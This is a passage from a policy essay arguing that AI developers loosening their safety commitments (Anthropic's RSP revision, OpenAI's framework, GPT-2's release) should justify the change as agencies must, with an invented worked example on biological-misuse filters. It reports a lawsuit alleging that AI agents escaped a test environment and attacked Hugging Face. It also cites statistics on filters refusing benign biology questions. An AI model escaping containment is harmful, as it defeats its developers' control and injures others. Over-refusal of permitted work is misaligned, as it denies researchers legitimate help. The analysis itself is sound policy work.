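OpenAI was less open about another change in the 2025 revision, which it left out of its list of changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, unless OpenAI planned to release their weights. Adler was still glad that OpenAI had updated the framework and acknowledged that it didn't have to. If an agency left one change out of its announcement, that change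 would be vulnerable in court.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, the latest major revision, took effect on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July. Version 3.0 removed the company's commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*.

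Anthropic explained that it had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on risks, but none had emerged. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", which could make the world less safe. Anthropic (2026) also said in its announcement that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced a roadmap of safety work, reports on its models' risks, and procedures for outside review.

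In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no such promises from AI companies. The research organization GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought a company did better to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but it feared that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything comparable.

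Anthropic openly admitted the change and gave its reasons at the time. It could keep its earlier view of how dangerous the models were and still argue that, because of competitors, a unilateral pause would not help. In this respect its argument resembles the EPA's reversal on lead paint more than the Tongass exemption. But the argument depends on a forecast of what rivals would do during a pause, and an agency would have to give its evidence for such a forecast.

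Anthropic had warned in a footnote to version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent ones. But the footnote covered only that situation, and most of the policy read as a firm promise. An obvious narrower change would have been to keep the promise to pause when a pause might work, for instance if Anthropic had a clear lead. The company seems to have considered something like this, since an appendix to version 3.0 sets out commitments that depend on its competitors.

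Reliance is harder to assess. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of the promise. Legislators may have relied on voluntary frameworks in general, because the findings in both the California and New York laws describe them as an established industry practice and neither law sets a minimum level of protection. The laws will therefore require less of companies that lower their commitments. But Anthropic (2026) describes its approach to managing risk as "iterative", so people who had read that could expect revisions. In *Regents*, such warnings could weaken a reliance claim but did not automatically defeat it.

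SB 53 may not have required Anthropic to justify this revision. The company published a separate framework for complying with the act shortly before it took effect, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer with two such documents may be able to loosen the voluntary one without triggering the 30-day duty. The act would still bar it from making any misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

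### Releasing a model it had withheld

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a developer lifting an access restriction. OpenAI announced the text-generating model in February but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news or spam. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated and complained that they could not check the company's results. OpenAI released successively larger versions over the following months, and the full one in November.

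OpenAI explained that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but it also published findings that counted against the release. People rated text from the full model as slightly more credible than text from the next largest version, and outside researchers had found that extremist groups could adapt the model for propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognized the full model's output about 95% of the time, but the company said this was not accurate enough to rely on alone.

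This was a good explanation by the standards courts apply to agencies. OpenAI addressed its original fear with evidence, and it had tried a narrower option by releasing smaller versions first. The weakest point was that a few months without much misuse of the smaller models did not show what people would do with the full one. The release was also irreversible, unlike the withdrawal of a crash standard, which a court can reverse. Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them, so a developer should give its reasons before it publishes the weights.

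### Writing the change into a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to prepare one. A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A company that wants to remove a safeguard can then look up which claims depended on it.

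Suppose a developer lets only verified security professionals use its model to search software for weaknesses, and now wants to open this feature to everyone. Its safety case claims that the feature will not noticeably increase cyberattacks, because identity checks keep most criminals out and a monitoring system caught 90% of the attacks in a trial. Opening the feature to everyone removes the identity checks. In the revised case, the developer should leave the original claim visible, mark the evidence it has lost and say what replaces it. If it ran the trial only with verified professionals, it needs a new trial, because criminals may be better at hiding their activity.

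If the developer decides to accept more risk because small firms need the feature to protect themselves but cannot pass the identity checks, it should estimate how many firms would benefit and how many more attacks it expects. It should explain why it did not admit small firms alone, and ask current users whether they rely on the restriction. The document should also name the person who made the decision, record any objections from safety staff and be dated before the change takes effect.

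A series of dated safety cases would give outsiders much of what the preambles to federal rules give them. But the company writes the argument and chooses the evidence, and people determined to release a product can usually find some support for doing so. An outside reviewer should therefore compare the old and new versions and have the power to ask for the test results.

### A stricter test from British safety law

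Under *Fox*, an agency can withdraw a safeguard that works because it now gives cost more weight. British workplace safety law is stricter. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

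The Health and Safety Executive, the main regulator, also resists arguments that use a cost-benefit analysis to justify removing an existing safeguard. Engineers call such an argument "reverse ALARP", after the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable". A company that has operated with a safeguard for years has shown that it is practicable, and will have trouble arguing otherwise. The regulator does not consider whether a particular company can afford a precaution, so it would give little weight to a developer's fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe would still need an answer.

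Applied strictly, this test would sometimes keep AI safeguards that should be replaced or removed. It works best when a company has already paid for most of the safeguard, as with a metal guard bolted to a machine. A misuse filter is a continuing burden because it uses computing power and blocks some legitimate requests. An evaluation for dangerous capabilities may also become useless as models improve. A workable version of the test would let a developer replace a safeguard at any time with one that protects at least as well. To remove a safeguard because of its burden, the developer would have to show that the continuing burden was grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. None of the three state laws requires this, but a developer could adopt the rule in its own framework, and SB 53 would then require the developer to follow it until the framework changed.

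### Where the comparison with agencies fails

An agency has to give the court the documents it considered, and challengers can search them for contradictions, whereas a company decides what to publish. GovAI notes that even Anthropic's new roadmap and risk reports rely largely on self-reporting. All three state laws also allow developers to redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A practitioner quoted in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* expected companies to redact the frameworks more heavily than their reports on individual models. Readers cannot tell whether a company has addressed its old test results if they cannot see them, though some secrecy is necessary because a precise account of how a filter fails would help people get around it.

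A company also has no comment period. Outsiders cannot suggest a narrower change or explain how they rely on the current safeguard if they first hear of the decision after it is made. A developer could fix this by publishing a proposed loosening a few weeks in advance, although competitors would then learn its plans.

The law also provides weaker remedies, because the penalty clause in SB 53 does not let a court restore a safeguard. The Attorney General can sometimes use other laws, as he did when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. It accuses OpenAI of deliberately omitting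 or removing safeguards while training and testing models, and cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to change its practices. But the case followed a serious incident, whereas people can challenge an agency's withdrawal of a rule before anyone is hurt. Developers also have a legitimate reason to remove some safeguards in testing, because they cannot measure what a model can do if it refuses the task. They then need a secure place to run the model, and the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI lacked one.

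Requiring a company to justify its changes also raises a constitutional problem. An agency has no free-speech right to withhold its reasons, but a company may object when the state requires it to explain its opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech. A developer could bring a similar challenge to the justification clause, especially if a state began rejecting explanations it found unpersuasive. A requirement to disclose facts, such as which commitments the company removed and what its latest tests found, would be easier to defend.

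Finally, the evidence about AI changes faster than the evidence about seatbelts. Anthropic moved its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months, which is hardly enough time for an agency to propose a rule and answer the comments. A developer that discovers a new kind of attack should be able to tighten its safeguards the same day and explain afterwards. It seldom has an equally urgent safety reason to loosen them, so the laws could reasonably require developers to justify loosening safeguards before they do it and keep the 30-day period for other changes.

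## A worked example: withdrawing a rule on biological misuse of AI

The rule in this example, its costs and its test results are invented, because no federal agency has yet made a rule of this kind. The studies and company documents that the agency might cite are real. In the example, as in the airbag case, nearly all companies chose the compliance method that turned out not to work, and the agency now wants to abolish the whole requirement.

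### The rule and its results

Suppose Congress told an agency to reduce the danger that people will use AI models to make biological weapons, and to weigh safety against cost. In 2024 the agency issued a rule that gave developers two options. They could install a filter, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, if it stopped 95% of a fixed set of harmful test requests. Or they could verify who their users were before letting them ask about sensitive biology. The agency expected verification to stop 90% of harmful requests.

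It also expected 60% of use to fall under filters and 40% under verification. Multiplying each option's share of use by the share of requests it stops, and adding the two results, gives the protection from the whole rule:

| | Use under filters | Use under verification | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2024 | 60%, of which filters stop 95% | 40%, of which verification stops 90% | 57% + 36% = 93% |
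| Result in 2026 | 1%, of which filters stop 95% | 99%, of which verification stops 10% | 0.95% + 9.9% = about 11% |
| Filters for everyone | 100%, of which filters stop 95% | None | 95% |

Developers preferred verification because it was cheap and did not annoy customers by blocking harmless questions. Most accepted a work email address and a ticked box, which almost anyone can supply.

The agency underestimated how much use would fall under verification and overestimated how well verification would work. The second error did far more damage. If 99% of use had fallen under verification but verification had worked as expected, the rule would still have stopped about 90% of harmful requests. If the share of use under verification had been as expected but verification had stopped only 10% of the harmful requests subject to it, the rule would have stopped 61% overall.

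The agency has therefore found that verification, as developers practice it, does not work. This is a good reason to remove or tighten the verification option, but not to doubt filters, which the agency still believes stop 95% of the test requests. If the agency repealed the whole rule on this finding alone, it would repeat NHTSA's mistake in *State Farm*.

### When repeal could still be justified

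The agency can still repeal the rule if it has a reason that also applies to filters. Cost is the most obvious one. Suppose filters for everyone would cost $600 million a year. Developers would pay $250 million to run them, and scientists would lose time worth $350 million when filters blocked legitimate work. The rule as it now operates costs $120 million.

Another amendment would require strict verification for everyone. This might stop 90% of harmful requests, but it would shut out students and patients who have no laboratory to vouch for them. A more promising amendment would filter the general public's requests and exempt verified researchers, who account for 5% of use. Suppose it cost $350 million. Even if verification still stopped only 10%, the rule would stop about 91% overall, because so little use would depend on verification.

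To compare these options with repeal, the agency needs to estimate the danger. Suppose a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage, and the chance of one falls in proportion to the share of harmful requests stopped. The table gives each option's yearly benefit minus its cost, in millions of dollars. Repeal counts as zero.

| Yearly chance of an attack with no rule | Rule as it now operates | Filters for everyone | Filters, with verified researchers exempt |
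|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | −87 | −315 | −78 |
| 0.5% | −66 | −125 | +104 |
| 1% | −12 | +350 | +558 |

Repeal is the best option in the first row and the second worst in the last. The yearly chance below which repeal is the better choice depends on which amendments the agency considers. It is about 0.63% if the agency compares repeal only with filters for everyone, and about 0.39% if it also considers the exemption for researchers. An agency that estimated the chance at 0.5% and overlooked the exemption would repeal a rule it should have amended.

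The figures for the exemption assume that harmful requests are spread across users in the same way as ordinary ones, but people with bad intentions would probably look for the weaker check. If 30% of harmful requests came through the researchers' route, the rule would stop only about 70% overall, and at 0.5% the exemption would roughly break even. The agency should test how easily an impostor can get verified before it relies on the 91% figure.

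The agency could repeal the rule for reasons other than cost. It might find that real attackers get past the filters by rewording their requests, or that they can get the same help from a model the rule does not cover. Either finding would weaken the case for filters as well as verification, but the agency would need evidence for it. It could also decide to value faster medical research more than it did in 2024, as long as it said so.

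### What the evidence says about novices

An agency that wanted to lower its estimate of the danger would probably start with a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a Massachusetts laboratory without an instructor for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 77 could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone.

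The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any other resource.

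The agency could fairly cite this as evidence that models had helped novices less than the models' scores on written biology tests suggested. The researchers had also turned off the models' safety filters, so the trial roughly measured how much help people would get without the rule, which is what the agency needs to know.

But the models may still have helped. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the internet group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

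That range is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Given the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So if the agency assumed in 2024 that AI would double a novice's chances, this trial does not contradict that assumption.

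The trial also provides little evidence about skilled users, since the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and it does not cover later models. The researchers warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". On the other hand, the trial could overstate the risk because the researchers provided the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

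### Later models and skilled users

For newer models, the agency would have to rely heavily on what developers report about their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released in September, applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1.** The model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them.
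- **CB-2.** The model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released the model with the same expanded biology safeguards as its more restricted Fable models. It found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of its top model that it offers to vetted users with lighter safeguards.

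Anthropic concedes in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that it is hard to be sure whether a model has reached CB-1, and describes its treatment of earlier models as conservative. Outside biology experts rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it saved them meaningful time. None rated it as highly as a world-leading expert. It made serious mistakes, such as getting quantities wrong by a factor of ten, and users who knew how to challenge its advice were more likely to catch them.

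This last observation fits the trial's results and suggests that the remaining danger lies with people who have some training. They can correct bad advice and keep the useful parts, while a novice may follow it until the experiment fails. Anthropic thought that its earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company has also blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The agency cannot learn from a trial of novices how much such people would gain.

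An agency should check a developer's judgment before accepting it, whether or not that judgment supports repeal. MCNAIR's review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, posted on the forum LessWrong, noted that the decision depended on labor-intensive evaluations. The agency could commission its own trial with current models and include trained biologists. The laboratory work in the 2025 trial took eight weeks, so unless repeal is urgent, the agency would have trouble explaining why it did not look for better evidence first.

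### Who relied on the rule

Suppose two developers spent $40 million on filters. They may complain that rivals saved money by checking email addresses instead, and that repeal would reward those rivals. The agency cannot refund the two developers, who can keep using the filters or turn them off. Their complaint deserves an answer but probably not much weight. Amending the rule to require filters would help them.

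Everyone an attack might hurt has an interest in the rule, and the agency has already counted that interest as a benefit. Some people may also have given up their own precautions because of the rule. For example, a university may have removed its own filter from the AI tools it gives students because the agency had said the rule would stop 93% of harmful requests, when it has actually been stopping 11%. The agency should tell such people about the failure immediately, whatever it decides about the rule.

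Researchers have the strongest complaint about filters. In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the general-use version of its top model, with filters that passed almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that safeguards of any kind triggered in under 5% of sessions, but that average covers all users, and biologists must have been affected far more often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

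Independent tests suggest that the problem continues. The biosecurity group SecureBio regularly gives models a set of 542 biology questions that experts have sorted by risk. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign questions until early November 2026, when the figure rose to 57%, still leaving more than four in ten unanswered.

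In the invented case, the agency has included the cost of the filters' false alarms in its $350 million. But many researchers also rely on the existing rule, because the verification option gives them access without a filter. A laboratory may have organized a drug project around that access. Before requiring filters for everyone, the agency would have to consider that reliance, just as it has to consider the developers' reliance before repealing the rule. This is another argument for the researchers' exemption.

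### An explanation that should fail

An agency in a hurry might publish the explanation in the left column. Every sentence in it has some basis in fact or resembles what agencies often write.

| The agency's text | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "We are streamlining our requirements on biological misuse." | It describes a repeal as streamlining and does not admit the change. |
| "User verification has stopped few dangerous requests, so the rule imposes costs without meaningful benefits." | The finding concerns only verification. The agency does not mention filters, which it still believes work. |
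| "A recent trial found that AI gives novices no significant help in the laboratory." | The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, and it tested neither skilled users nor current models. |
| "A leading developer has concluded that its model does not enable novel weapons." | It omits the same developer's decision to treat the model as able to help with known weapons and to keep its safeguards. |
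| "The benefits of further regulation are substantially uncertain." | It does not explain the uncertainty or say why the agency did not commission a new trial. |
| "We have carefully considered all comments, including those on reliance." | It does not identify anyone who relied on the rule or say how much weight their interests received. |

The agency might have had a lawful reason for repeal, such as the cost of filters, but a court could not find one here, and the agency's lawyers could not add one later.

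### An explanation that should pass

The next version also repeals the whole rule. It relies on a trial the agency ran in 2026, which, like the rule, is fictional.

| The agency's text | What it does |
|---|---|
| "In 2024 we required developers to filter dangerous biology requests or verify their users. We are repealing that requirement." | Admits the change |
| "We expected it to stop 93% of dangerous requests. It stops about 11%, because 99% of use falls under verification, which stops only 10%." | Answers the earlier forecast |
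| "Filters work. Requiring them for everyone would stop 95% but cost $600 million a year. Exempting verified researchers would stop about 91% and cost $350 million. Strict verification for everyone would shut out students and patients." | Considers the alternatives within the existing policy |
| "In 2024 we put the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack at 1% without the rule. We now estimate 0.3%, because in our 2026 trial current models helped novices and trained biologists much less than we had assumed." | Contradicts an earlier finding openly and gives the new evidence |
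| "At 0.3%, the cheaper amendment would prevent about $270 million of harm a year, less than it costs. Above 0.4%, we would choose it instead." | Gives the reason for repeal and says what would change the result |
| "Two developers spent $40 million on filters, and some universities dropped their own. We are delaying repeal by a year so that they can adjust." | Identifies reliance and responds to it |

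The decision to repeal the rule depends entirely on the 0.3% estimate, and a slightly higher estimate would reverse it. Opponents could therefore question whether the trial was large enough, whether the agency left out the most capable models, and how it got from laboratory results to the yearly chance of an attack. The agency would have to publish its method in the proposal so that people could comment on it. If the record supported the estimate, a court would probably uphold the repeal, even if the judges would have preferred the amendment.

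An agency could not honestly write the fourth passage based on the 2025 trial. The trial does not rule out a substantial effect even on novices, and Anthropic's more recent evaluations give some reason to think skilled users would benefit more.

### Loosening the rule in stages

An agency that doubts the rule's value but lacks the evidence to repeal it could loosen it gradually. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 in August 2026, when it replaced the original filter with a narrower one that let through more everyday questions about health and biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, but life scientists can now use several of its models with lighter safeguards through a verification program.

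Anthropic explained why it had begun with such a broad filter, what it was changing and which legitimate users it was still turning away. It said the new filter would still generally catch harmful requests, but gave no figure for how many would get through. An agency would need that figure, because any filter can reduce false alarms by blocking less.

The invented rule could change in three steps:

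1. **At once.** The agency ends the verification option for the general public and gives developers six months to install filters. Verified researchers keep their access, but developers must confirm their identity with their employer.
2. **After six months.** A developer may narrow its filter if the new version answers more benign questions and still stops 95% of harmful ones. The agency replaces the test questions regularly, so that developers cannot simply train their filters on a set they already know.
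3. **After a new trial.** The agency lifts the filter requirement for any model that gives novices and trained biologists no more useful help than an internet search. Other models keep their filters.

The agency should also decide in advance when it will tighten the rule again. For example, it might hire testers to pose as researchers and suspend a developer's exemption if more than one in five get through. If it puts these conditions into the amended rule after notice and comment, it can apply them later without reopening the whole policy, though it will still need evidence that a developer has met them.

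This plan costs more to run than repeal and delays relief for developers whose models may be harmless. The agency also needs enough skilled staff to run the tests. But if it has misjudged the danger at the second step, it can order developers to restore the broader filters. The agency should be slower to lift the requirement for models whose weights anyone can download, because it could not undo that step.
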